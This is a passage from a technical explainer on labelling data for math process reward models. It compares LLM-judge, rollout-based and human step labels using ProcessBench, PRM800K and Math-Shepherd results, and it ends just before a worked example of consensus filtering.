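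$$v = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

A judge can reach v = s without checking anything, by calling every step correct (a = 1, b = 0). To exceed s, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones, which is a weak requirement for a source of training labels.

A judge may also miss more errors in solutions from its own model family, because it would make the same mistakes. Qwen models wrote about 69% of the solutions in ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself wrote 254 of them, so any such bias has probably lowered the Qwen judges' error detection relative to GPT-4o and o1-mini. ProcessBench doesn't break down its judge results by the model that wrote each solution, but the benchmark file includes that information, so the bias would be easy to test for.

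Hard2Verify breaks down results for judges that check their own solutions, a narrower case than checking those of a model from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own work. This may reflect favouritism, but GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot. GPT-5 accepted correct steps at similar rates whichever model wrote them, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps from every model. These results neither establish nor rule out a family bias.

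A plausible final answer could also lead a judge to pass a flawed solution. ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions with correct answers, and their share of the flawed solutions rises from 3% on GSM8K to 34% on Omni-MATH. Such solutions might therefore explain some of the fall in error detection on harder sets. Zheng and colleagues report one figure for all flawed solutions together, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

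The totals that Wu and colleagues report limit how large the effect can be. A judge that only compared final answers with the reference answer would be right about whether an error exists in every case except the 521 flawed solutions with correct answers, for an accuracy of 84.7%. With the reference answer in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b was right 95.7% of the time, or wrong on about 146 solutions. Even if all of those were flawed solutions with correct answers, it still reported an error in at least 375 of the 521, or 72%. So a strong judge can usually tell that a solution contains an error even when the final answer is correct, at least on solutions of this difficulty. But the weaker R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 93.3% to 87.4% accuracy on the same question when it was shown the reference answer, close to the 84.7% it would get by matching final answers alone.

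## How rollout labels go wrong

Judges mostly go wrong by overlooking errors, while rollout labels go wrong for other reasons, so a judge can catch some of the mistakes in rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues followed the Math-Shepherd recipe on about 500,000 problems with known answers. They collected six to eight solutions per problem and sampled eight rollouts from the end of each step. The model that wrote the rollouts, called the completion model, was a Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model the same size as the model that wrote the solution. They labeled a step correct if at least one rollout reached the known answer, and wrong otherwise. The first step labeled wrong is the solution's first-error label.

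Suppose a completion model continues the cos 568° solution from step 3, which falsely sets cos 208° equal to cos(−28°). Most rollouts would probably end at 28. But one might go back, correct the sign because 208° lies in the third quadrant, where cosine is negative, and reach 152. Another might apply the same false identity again, turn cos 28° into cos 152°, and reach 152 without correcting the error. Either rollout is enough to give step 3 a positive label. If all eight rollouts from step 4 then fail, the first-error label is step 4 instead of step 3.

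The opposite error could happen at step 2, the correct subtraction 568 − 360 = 208. Qwen2-7B-Instruct made a mistake right after that step, and a completion model with the same weakness might make one there eight times in a row. Step 2 would then be labeled as the first error.

### How often each error happens

Let p be the probability that a single rollout from a given step reaches the known answer. The model samples the rollouts independently, so all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8, and the chance of a positive label is

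$$P(\text{positive label}) = 1-(1-p)^8$$

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies PRMs for problems with images, gives the same formula for any number of rollouts.

The values of p here are assumed, since nobody knows the true ones. If a wrong step has p = 0.05, because the completion model repairs it once in twenty tries, it passes with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, when eight rollouts are used. If a correct step in a hard problem has p = 0.2, it fails with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%. The table adds a wrong step that the model repairs half the time, and gives results for a stricter rule and for more rollouts.

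| Step (assumed p) | Passes with 1 success in 8 | Passes with 2 successes in 8 | Passes with 1 success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rarely repaired (0.05) | 34% | 6% | 56% |
| Correct, hard problem (0.2) | 83% | 50% | 97% |
| Wrong, often repaired (0.5) | 99.6% | 96% | almost 100% |

A flawless solution gets the right label only if every step passes, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. Suppose a flawless six-step solution has p = 0.2 after each of the first five steps. The sixth step states the answer, so it is almost certain to pass. Each of the other five passes with probability 0.83, so the chance that all five pass is 0.83^5, or about 40%. The other 60% of such flawless solutions would receive a first-error label.

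A positive label based on a single success is also very weak evidence that the step is correct. Suppose that wrong steps with p = 0.05 and correct steps with p = 0.2 are equally common. By Bayes' rule, a step with exactly one success in eight rollouts has a 55% probability of being correct. With two successes the probability is 85%, and with none it is 20%. Li and colleagues make the same point with a more general model, in which p varies continuously from step to step. The fewer successes a positive step has, the more likely its true success rate is low.

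### Why a stricter cut-off made things worse

Zhang and colleagues tested whether requiring more than one success would help, using 3 million training samples and cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. The trained PRMs got worse on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench as the cut-off rose, so the team kept the rule that any success is enough.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 rollouts per step. They fine-tuned two vision-language models on 565,000 labelled solutions and measured how well the resulting PRMs classified steps that humans had labelled. Requiring one, two or three successful rollouts gave F1 scores of 65.1, 64.3 and 63.0 with InternVL2.5-8B, and 65.6, 65.3 and 62.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (These scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1.) Requiring a second success lowered F1 only slightly. With one training run per setting, chance can't be ruled out, but the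 drop at three is larger and appears in both models.

The table above suggests why. Requiring a second success cuts the pass rate of the rarely repaired wrong step from 34% to 6%, but it also raises the failure rate of the correct step from 17% to 50%. Correct steps are also far more common. In the data that Li and colleagues used, only 3.6% of 3.17 million steps had no success in 16 rollouts. A stricter cut-off therefore probably mislabels many correct steps as wrong for each wrong step it catches. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, that stricter cut-offs mislabel hard cases as wrong. The lenient rule still passes many wrong steps, but it works best because the stricter rules do more damage.

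Sampling more rollouts doesn't solve the problem either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, point out that the number of successes among N rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The observed success rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Doubling the rollouts from eight to sixteen improves the estimate of p, reducing its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.10 when p = 0.2. But under the any-success rule, the extra rollouts also give the completion model more chances to repair a wrong step. At p = 0.05, the chance that the step passes rises from 34% to 56%, and with enough rollouts, every step from which success is possible will pass.

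### Success is not the same as correctness

Rollouts estimate p, the probability that the solution will eventually reach the right answer. Even an exact value of p wouldn't settle whether the current step is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a value model, which predicts eventual success, and a PRM, which assesses the current step. A judge assesses the step by checking whether it is true and follows from what comes before it.

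A correct step has a low p if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completion model, and an incorrect step has a high p if the model easily corrects the error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on the completion model as the basic conflict in rollout labelling.

Estimates of future success cause problems when a pipeline uses them in place of correctness labels, but they are still useful for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues consider them well suited to guiding a search, where a correct step can still lead to a dead end. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses both kinds of label, with DeepSeek-V3 judging whether each step is correct and rollouts separately estimating the chance of success.

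Rollout labels also depend on the reference answer. If it is wrong, correct rollouts count as failures, and the label can mark an error in a flawless solution. In *SCAN*, a study of noise in rollout labels, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw performance drop markedly when they added synthetic mathematics problems to their training data. They suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. A judge that doesn't see the reference answer can't be misled by it.

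### Error rates against human labels

Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with the human step labels in part of the PRM800K test set. They used seven completion models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the any-success rule. The rollout labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, compared with about half for coin flips. Larger models did no better. The 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%.

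They also estimated how much of the error comes from repairs. A judge read each successful rollout and discounted it as evidence for a step if the rollout later corrected that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completion model and judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and a judge twice that size raised it to 71.0%. For the mathematics models, agreement rose by one to four points. So much of the remaining error probably comes from unacknowledged repairs, such as two mistakes that cancel, and from rollouts that fail after a correct step, though the judge may also have missed some acknowledged repairs.

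Ding and colleagues looked at where in a solution the errors fall. They ran eight rollouts per step on ProcessBench with four completion models and compared the resulting first-error labels with those of the human experts. A label that comes too early, or marks an error in a flawless solution, underestimates correctness. A label that comes too late, or misses the error, overestimates it. They also had each model attempt each problem 16 times from the start, and they call the share of correct attempts the model's self-confidence, although it is a solve rate.

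Underestimates occurred mostly on problems with a low solve rate, where the completion model often fails even from a correct start. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, overestimates occurred mostly on problems with a high solve rate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the model's ability to correct errors. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, overestimates were spread more evenly. Larger completion models may have done no better in the study by Xie and colleagues because a stronger model fails less often from correct steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones.

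Ding and colleagues conclude that the completion model's strength should match the problem's difficulty. A strong model on a very easy problem may reach the right answer from any starting point, and a weak model on an Olympiad problem may never reach it. In both cases, the rollouts can't separate correct steps from wrong ones.

Correct labels were most common on problems with a high solve rate. When a label on such a problem marked the wrong step, that step usually came after the actual error, and small misses were more common than large ones. This fits the cosine example, where a repair at step 3 moves the label to step 4.

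Ding and colleagues put the overall share of noisy labels at 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used as a judge with eight votes, got about 40% of ProcessBench labels wrong. The comparison favours the judge because it is roughly ten times larger than either completion model, but it still shows that rollouts from a small model are a poor substitute for reading the solution.

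Completion models that reason at length may make overestimates more common. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns that models that reflect on and correct their work are more likely to complete a successful rollout from a wrong step. The completion models in the studies above mostly predate this style of reasoning.

### Right answers reached through wrong steps

Rollouts are least reliable on solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. In ProcessBench, the share of correct-answer solutions with flawed reasoning rises from 3.5% for GSM8K to 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found that this share rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend when they had people check correct-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

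When a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, and the completion model is similar to the one that wrote it, as in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, at least one of the eight rollouts from that step is likely to reach the right answer too. If each rollout has an assumed 0.5 chance of doing so, the wrong step passes 99.6% of the time. The final step passes almost automatically because it already contains the right answer. The most likely label is therefore "no error", and more rollouts make that label even more likely.

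Ding and colleagues list this as a kind of noise that rollouts can't deal with effectively, but their pipeline doesn't check for it. To save compute, it accepts solutions with correct answers as flawless when the problem has a high solve rate, without running rollouts on their steps. This is fairly safe on easy problems, but on problems like those in Omni-MATH it could mislabel a large share of the solutions with correct answers.

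A judge is much more likely to catch the error here because it reads the wrong step itself. By the earlier estimate, gpt-oss-120b reported an error in at least 72% of such solutions in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the more lenient judge in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, probably caught far fewer of these errors on the hardest problems.

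## Human, rollout and judge labels compared on error detection

Rollouts and judges mislabel different solutions, but these errors matter to someone building a PRM only if they carry over into the trained model. Training can average out some label noise, or the PRM can learn the labeller's systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four labelled datasets and evaluating the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench.

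Two of the datasets contain the same 860,000 solutions, which Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote. One takes its labels from eight rollouts per step by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, using the any-success rule, and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. For human labels, the team used PRM800K, which had about 264,000 samples after they removed overlap with the test set. They also trained a PRM on the 440,000 Math-Shepherd solutions with their original rollout labels.

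Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error, then the percentage of flawless solutions it passed.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K, 264,000) | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge (860,000) | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
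| Rollouts (the same 860,000) | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd, 440,000) | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |

PRM800K, the smallest dataset, produced the best PRM. It contains only MATH problems, yet its PRM also has the highest F1 on both Olympiad-level sets. On GSM8K, however, rollout labels on the 860,000 solutions gave the highest F1, at 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels.

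### Fewer false alarms or more errors found

The PRM trained on judge labels was better on average at finding errors than the one trained on rollout labels, but it found more only on the Olympiad-level sets, where it found about twice as many. On the two easier sets it found fewer. It found 44.0% of the errors in GSM8K solutions, compared with 62.3% for the rollout-trained PRM, and was slightly behind on MATH.

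The two PRMs differ more in how often they pass flawless solutions. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM passed 41.3% of them and the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1%. Across all of ProcessBench, with each set weighted by its number of solutions, the rollout-trained PRM found 23% of errors and passed 63% of flawless solutions, while the judge-trained PRM found 28% of errors and passed 96% of flawless solutions.

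The judge-trained PRM's average F1 is 6.4 points higher than the rollout-trained PRM's, and fewer false alarms account for between 2.8 and 4.6 of those points. This is a range because F1 is a harmonic mean, so the effects of error detection and accuracy on flawless solutions don't simply add up. With the judge-trained PRM's accuracy on flawless solutions, the rollout-trained PRM's average F1 would rise from 40.1 to 42.9, a gain of 2.8 points. With the judge-trained PRM's error detection instead, it would rise to 41.9, leaving 4.6 points for accuracy on flawless solutions.

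This split varies a lot with problem difficulty. On OlympiadBench, both PRMs miss most errors, so F1, as a harmonic mean, stays close to the low error-detection figure. The rollout-trained PRM's F1 there would rise only from 19.4 to 22.5 if it passed as many flawless solutions as the judge-trained PRM, but to 30.9 if it matched that PRM's error detection instead.

Both patterns fit the errors in the labels. On hard problems, rollouts from correct steps often fail, while the judge tends to pass flawed solutions. The judge-trained PRM was even more lenient than the judge with eight votes, finding fewer errors and passing more flawless solutions on all four sets. Some loss in error detection is expected, since the PRM has a tenth of the judge's parameters and must score each step without writing out any checks.

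Rollout labels alone may not explain the false alarms. The Math-Shepherd PRM was also trained on rollout labels, but it passed about 94% or more of the flawless solutions on every set, though it hardly ever finds an error in a solution to a hard problem. The two rollout datasets differ in their problems, solutions and completion models, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

The larger rollout dataset's gain over Math-Shepherd, from 28.9 to 40.1, probably came from something other than its size. Zhang and colleagues read the gain as a sign that more data still helps, but in their own preliminary experiment, several times as much data of the same kind apparently brought no improvement. That experiment used about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, or at least 3 million solutions, and the resulting PRM scored 40.2. It also raised even more false alarms on hard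 problems, passing just 28.0% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions.

### Best-of-8 reverses the order

The same four PRMs also picked one of eight solutions, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for each problem in seven benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of picks with the right final answer on four of the benchmarks and the average over all seven.

| Method | MATH | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | MMLU STEM | Average of seven |
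|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no PRM | 87.1 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Rollouts (860,000) | 87.6 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 71.9 | 65.9 |
| Judge (860,000) | 86.8 | 39.0 | 43.7 | 71.9 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 86.9 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 86.5 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 69.3 | 64.3 |

The first three PRMs rank in reverse order on ProcessBench, while the Math-Shepherd PRM ranks last on both tests.

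The gaps are very small. Rollout labels lead human labels by 1.0 point, but the lead shrinks to 0.4 points without Minerva Math, a benchmark of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems. The 4.8-point difference on that benchmark amounts to 13 problems. All four PRMs did worse on this test than majority voting, which needs no PRM.

The preliminary experiment also gives an idea of how much these scores move for other reasons. In it, the team trained one PRM on hard rollout labels and another on soft ones, using the same data. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, but on best-of-8 they scored 65.5 and 64.4. That 1.1-point difference, from a change in the form of the labels, is as large as the gap between rollout and human labels.

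### Why a better error detector might pick worse

Zhang and colleagues treat the reversal as real and attribute it to best-of-N, which checks only the final answer and so can penalize a PRM for catching an error. If the only attempt at the cosine problem that reaches the correct answer, 152, does so through two sign errors that cancel, a PRM that catches them may pick an attempt that ends in 28, while a PRM that misses them can get full credit.

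The PRMs released at the time overlooked many errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. According to the rates Zhang and colleagues report for these solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in about 4% of them and the PRM trained on PRM800K in about 33%. The team adds that on these solutions, too, the human, judge and rollout datasets rank in the opposite order from best-of-8.

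They also looked at which step receives the lowest score. A solution's total score depends heavily on this step, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. For four of the released PRMs they examined, including the original Math-Shepherd model, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these PRMs partly act like outcome reward models. The team attributes this to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N.

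This evidence supports the general claim that best-of-N is a poor test of error detection, but it is weaker as an explanation of the reversal. If flawed solutions with correct answers caused the reversal, rollout labels should have their biggest advantage on hard problems, where such solutions are most common. But on OlympiadBench, the hardest mathematics set of the seven, human labels score higher than rollout labels, 44.0 to 43.6. The 0.4-point difference is far too small to refute the explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

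PRM800K's narrow coverage is at least as plausible a cause. It has only MATH problems, and the PRM trained on it falls furthest behind the rollout-trained one on Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, the benchmarks with science questions. Coverage can't fully explain the results, because judge labels also trail rollout labels on Minerva Math, by eight problems, even though both sets of labels are for the same solutions. But a gap of eight problems may be chance.

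In the same study, best-of-8 accuracy depended little on a judge's ability to find errors. Two judges each marked every step and chose the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 65.5% right, and QwQ-32B-Preview, whose F1 on ProcessBench is about ten points higher, got 65.3%. When the judges instead compared solutions in pairs, in a knockout tournament, QwQ-32B-Preview rose to 67.6% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 66.6%. The selection method therefore made more difference than the ten-point gap in F1.

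### Scoring a whole solution

The best-of-8 results above multiply the step scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits human and judge labels but not rollout labels. A PRM trained on rollout labels predicts, at every step, the chance of reaching the right answer, so a low early score may mean only that much hard work remains. At the last step no work remains, and the score already reflects the whole solution.

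An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a rollout-trained PRM scores two four-step solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a difficult approach carried through | 0.40, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B, a safer start with a doubtful end | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The product and the minimum both rank B higher because they penalise A for its early difficulty, even though A later recovers. The last score ranks A higher, but it would be a bad choice for a PRM that scores the correctness of each step. If the steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.80, the error is in step 3, and a rule that uses only the last score misses it. The training targets also stop at the first error, so such a PRM has learned very little about the last step of a solution that went wrong earlier.

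The team reports that last-step scoring worked clearly better for rollout-trained PRMs, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed scores are less tidy. These are the best-of-8 averages for the PRMs whose label source is known, with the 7-billion-parameter solving model:

| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
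| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

Only one of these four rollout-trained PRMs did best with the last score. With solutions from the 72-billion-parameter solving model, none did, and the two RLHFlow models scored 1.8 to 2.8 points lower with the last score than with the product. The argument about what the scores mean is sound, but developers should still try all three rules on the PRM they are using.

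The reversal also depends on the rule for combining step scores. Taking the minimum instead of the product raises the human-labelled PRM from 64.9 to 65.6. With the product, the judge-trained PRM scores 65.3, and the rollout-trained PRM is only 0.3 above the human-labelled PRM's new score. Choosing the best rule for each PRM would be fairer and, according to the team, would also raise the rollout-trained PRM. Because the order of the PRMs can change with the rule, it is weak evidence about the labels.

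### Confounds

The comparison between judge and rollout labels is the best controlled, because the problems, solutions and base model are the same. But the judge has 72 billion parameters, while the rollouts came from models the same size as the one that wrote the solution, in some cases 7 billion. The rollouts were also checked against the known answers, which the judge prompt doesn't include. The result applies to one fairly lenient judge from 2024 and one way of turning rollouts into labels. A stronger judge, such as the one Duan and colleagues used, would probably widen the gap.

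A more important difference is that the human and judge labels cover different solutions. Lightman and colleagues filled PRM800K mostly with wrong solutions that their PRM had scored highly, and such a dataset might train a good error detector even if its labels were no better than a judge's. The ten-point gap between human and judge labels therefore reflects all the differences between PRM800K and the Qwen dataset, and how much of it is due to the annotators is unknown. A direct test would be to run a judge over the PRM800K solutions and train a second PRM on its labels.

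Some differences between the datasets put the human labels at a disadvantage. PRM800K covers a single set of problems, and its solutions come from a different model family than those in ProcessBench, most of which Qwen models wrote. The Qwen dataset is closer to ProcessBench in both respects. PRM800K is also less varied than its 264,000 samples suggest. It holds about 75,000 solutions, so many of the samples must share their opening steps.

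PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which is also the source of ProcessBench's MATH problems. Any shared problems left in the training data could have inflated the MATH score. Zhang and colleagues removed overlap with the test set, and human labels also lead on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which don't have this overlap.

Human training labels also have a subtler advantage, because they follow conventions similar to those of the ProcessBench labels. In both cases people read the solution and marked the earliest mistake. The judge is prompted to do the same task, and the team that wrote the prompt shares several members with the team that built ProcessBench. Rollout labels instead measure the chance of success, so a PRM could predict that chance perfectly and still miss errors that the completion model usually repairs. The comparison is fair if the goal is to locate errors,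 but ProcessBench may underrate rollout labels if the goal is to steer a search.

The scores also depend on the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. A lower threshold would make the rollout-trained PRM pass more flawless solutions and find fewer errors. Some of its false alarms may therefore come from a threshold that suits easy problems but not hard ones. Comparing the PRMs over a range of thresholds would distinguish this from an inability to tell right steps from wrong ones.

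With these reservations, the firmest result is that rollout labels perform poorly on hard problems. This holds for Math-Shepherd, the 860,000 solutions and the preliminary experiment. The advantage of judge labels over rollout labels on identical solutions is also credible, at least for false alarms, since a 56-point difference on flawless OlympiadBench solutions is unlikely to be chance. Human labels are plausibly better, but the comparison is confounded, and the best-of-8 ranking is too fragile to support conclusions.

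### Final-answer labels on the same solutions

Two later studies hold the solutions fixed and vary the labels and the training method. Both provide evidence about rollout labels, but their main results don't include a PRM trained only on a judge's labels.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, independently replicated the weakest result in the Qwen comparison. They trained PRMs on the Math-Shepherd solutions with the same base model as Zhang and colleagues. With the original rollout labels, their PRM reached an average F1 of 27.8, compared with the 28.9 that the Qwen team reported, and the scores on the four sets agree to within about three points.

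Jia and colleagues then threw away the rollout labels and kept only whether each solution's final answer was right. Their method starts from the idea that a solution is wrong if any part of it is wrong. The PRM estimates, after each step t, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error, and a weighted average turns these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

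Training compares this prediction with the final-answer label. Steps with higher error probabilities get larger weights, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. If the four steps of the cosine solution get error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90, their plain average is 0.49, while the formula gives 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. When Jia and colleagues tried using the highest value instead, the PRM learned to judge only the finished solution and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps.

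With this method, final-answer labels gave an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for the rollout labels. With a smaller base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. The team chose α = 1 based on its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gives the method a slight advantage. However, most of the gain on the smaller model also appears on the other three parts.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, got a higher score from the same solutions, the same base model and the same kind of label. They mark every step of a solution correct if its final answer is right, and every step wrong if it isn't. The cosine solution becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), although its first two steps are fine. To keep such labels from doing too much damage, the PRM divides its probability among right, wrong and a third option, the buffer, which stands for uncertainty. For a step labelled wrong, the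 loss is

$$-\log(p_{\text{wrong}}+\beta\,p_{\text{buffer}})$$

where β is 1 with probability p_buffer and otherwise 0. If the PRM gives the correct step 2 a 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer, the loss is 2.30 when β = 0 and 0.92 when β = 1, or 1.89 on average. The buffer thus softens the penalty for disagreeing with a doubtful label. The randomness is there because a PRM that could always use the buffer would put all its probability there and learn nothing. The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much, since its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

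FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, more than 24 points above the PRM trained on rollout labels and 3.5 below the one trained on human labels. However, Sun and colleagues found their best threshold, 0.9, on ProcessBench itself. Their results also varied widely. The score was 49.1 with a fifth of the data, 41.7 with two fifths and 53.0 with all of it. With a fifth of the data, raising the weight on the last step from 3 to 5 lowered the score from 49.1 to 35.9. Without the random buffer factor and the extra weight, the score was 28.5, about the same as with rollout labels.

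That last number suggests that final-answer labels aren't much better than rollout labels in themselves, but that the right training method gets more out of them than ordinary training gets out of rollout labels. This is still a problem for Math-Shepherd, which used eight rollouts per step to improve on labels that were available without any rollouts. It also means that a ten-point difference between two label sources can disappear when the training method changes. The two teams' best scores, 40.2 and 53.0, differ by more than that even though the labels were identical.

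Jia and colleagues ran a similar test on PRM800K with Qwen3-4B as the base model. They reduced the human step labels to one label per solution, which records whether the annotators found any error. A PRM trained on these labels came close to one trained on the full step labels. Because annotators read the solutions, these labels avoid the usual problem of marking flawed solutions as correct when their final answers are right. Much of the value of human annotation may therefore come from knowing that a solution contains an error, and less from knowing exactly where it is. The best α was 0.2 here and 1 on Math-Shepherd, so the method needs tuning for each dataset.

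### A second reversal

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, found another case in which best-of-N and ProcessBench give conflicting results. In their method, RSP, the PRM estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Human step labels train the PRM's estimates for the intermediate steps, while final-answer labels train those for the last step and, through the chain of probabilities, the steps before it. The best-of-N column in the table averages results over six solving models and five values of N, from 8 to 128, on MATH500, a 500-problem test set from MATH.

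| PRM | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Judge and rollouts in agreement | 70.5 | 74.1 |
| RSP | Human (20% of PRM800K) and final answers | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary PRM | Human (20% of PRM800K) | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| OVM | Final answers | 37.6 | 73.9 |

OVM, which uses the final-answer label as the target for every step, is 33 points worse than Qwen's PRM at finding errors but almost as good at picking solutions. It also beats the PRM with human labels by 4.8 points on best-of-N, compared with a reversal of 1.0 point in the Qwen comparison.

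The scoring rule explains part of this reversal. Gan and colleagues score each solution by its last step, where OVM learned to predict the final answer. By Zhang and colleagues' argument, this is the wrong rule for a PRM trained on human labels. The reversal also depends heavily on one solving model, a DeepSeek model that reasons at length. On its solutions, the PRM with human labels picked the right answer 46.0% of the time, which is worse than taking a single sample (51.6%). Without that model, the reversal shrinks to about 2.5 points. The training solutions also differ, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels.

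For a closer comparison, the team in the same study trained RSP on one type of label at a time. It scored 58.3 on ProcessBench with human labels alone and 56.2 with final-answer labels alone, a gap of 2.1 points, compared with 19 points for ordinary training in the table. The final-answer labels are probably cleaner than those from Math-Shepherd, because a large reward model helped select high-confidence solutions. Even so, the result agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that the training method can make up for much of the difference between label sources.

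Jia and colleagues' best-of-N results support the same conclusion without human labels. Of the six methods they compared, the Math-Shepherd labels and a denoised version of them had the lowest F1, but the Math-Shepherd labels ranked third at picking solutions and the denoised version ranked second. The method with the second-highest F1 ranked only fourth at picking solutions. Their own method ranked first on both tests, so the two abilities aren't opposed, but performance on one poorly predicts performance on the other.

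Scores also vary between papers for the same PRM. Zhang and colleagues report 73.5 for Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, but Gan and colleagues measured 70.5. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists 58.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, compared with the original figure of 56.5. Differences of two or three points between papers should therefore carry little weight.

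Pala and colleagues also show that a PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model can score higher on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 65.2 rather than 56.5. They had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, sort the steps that annotators had marked wrong into mathematical errors and inconsistencies with earlier steps or the problem. If it found nothing wrong with such a step, they dropped the sample. Their PRM predicts these error types before it scores the step. Predicting everything at once lowered its PRMBench score by only 0.6 points, so the separate predictions may matter less than the richer labels, the filtering or other details of training. Adding 55,000 samples on which the reasoning model agreed with existing rollout labels raised the ProcessBench F1 further, to 69.5.

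## Keeping only the solutions on which judge and rollouts agree

Judges mostly overlook errors, while rollouts can repair a wrong step or fail after a correct one. If the two methods err on different solutions, a label they agree on should be more reliable than a label from either one alone. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea in what they call consensus filtering. They label every solution both ways and train only on those whose two first-error labels match. The Qwen team used consensus filtering to build the two PRMs it released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

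### The filter step by step

The filter needs solutions to problems with known answers. For each solution, the procedure is:

1. Sample eight rollouts from the end of every step and compare their answers with the known one. The rollout label is the first step from which no rollout succeeds, or "no error" if every step has at least one success.
2. Have the judge check the solution paragraph by paragraph. The judge label is the paragraph it rejects, or "no error" if it accepts them all.
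3. Keep the solution if the two labels are identical. Otherwise discard it.
4. Convert the shared label into training targets as usual.

Here is the filter applied to five invented solutions of four steps each.

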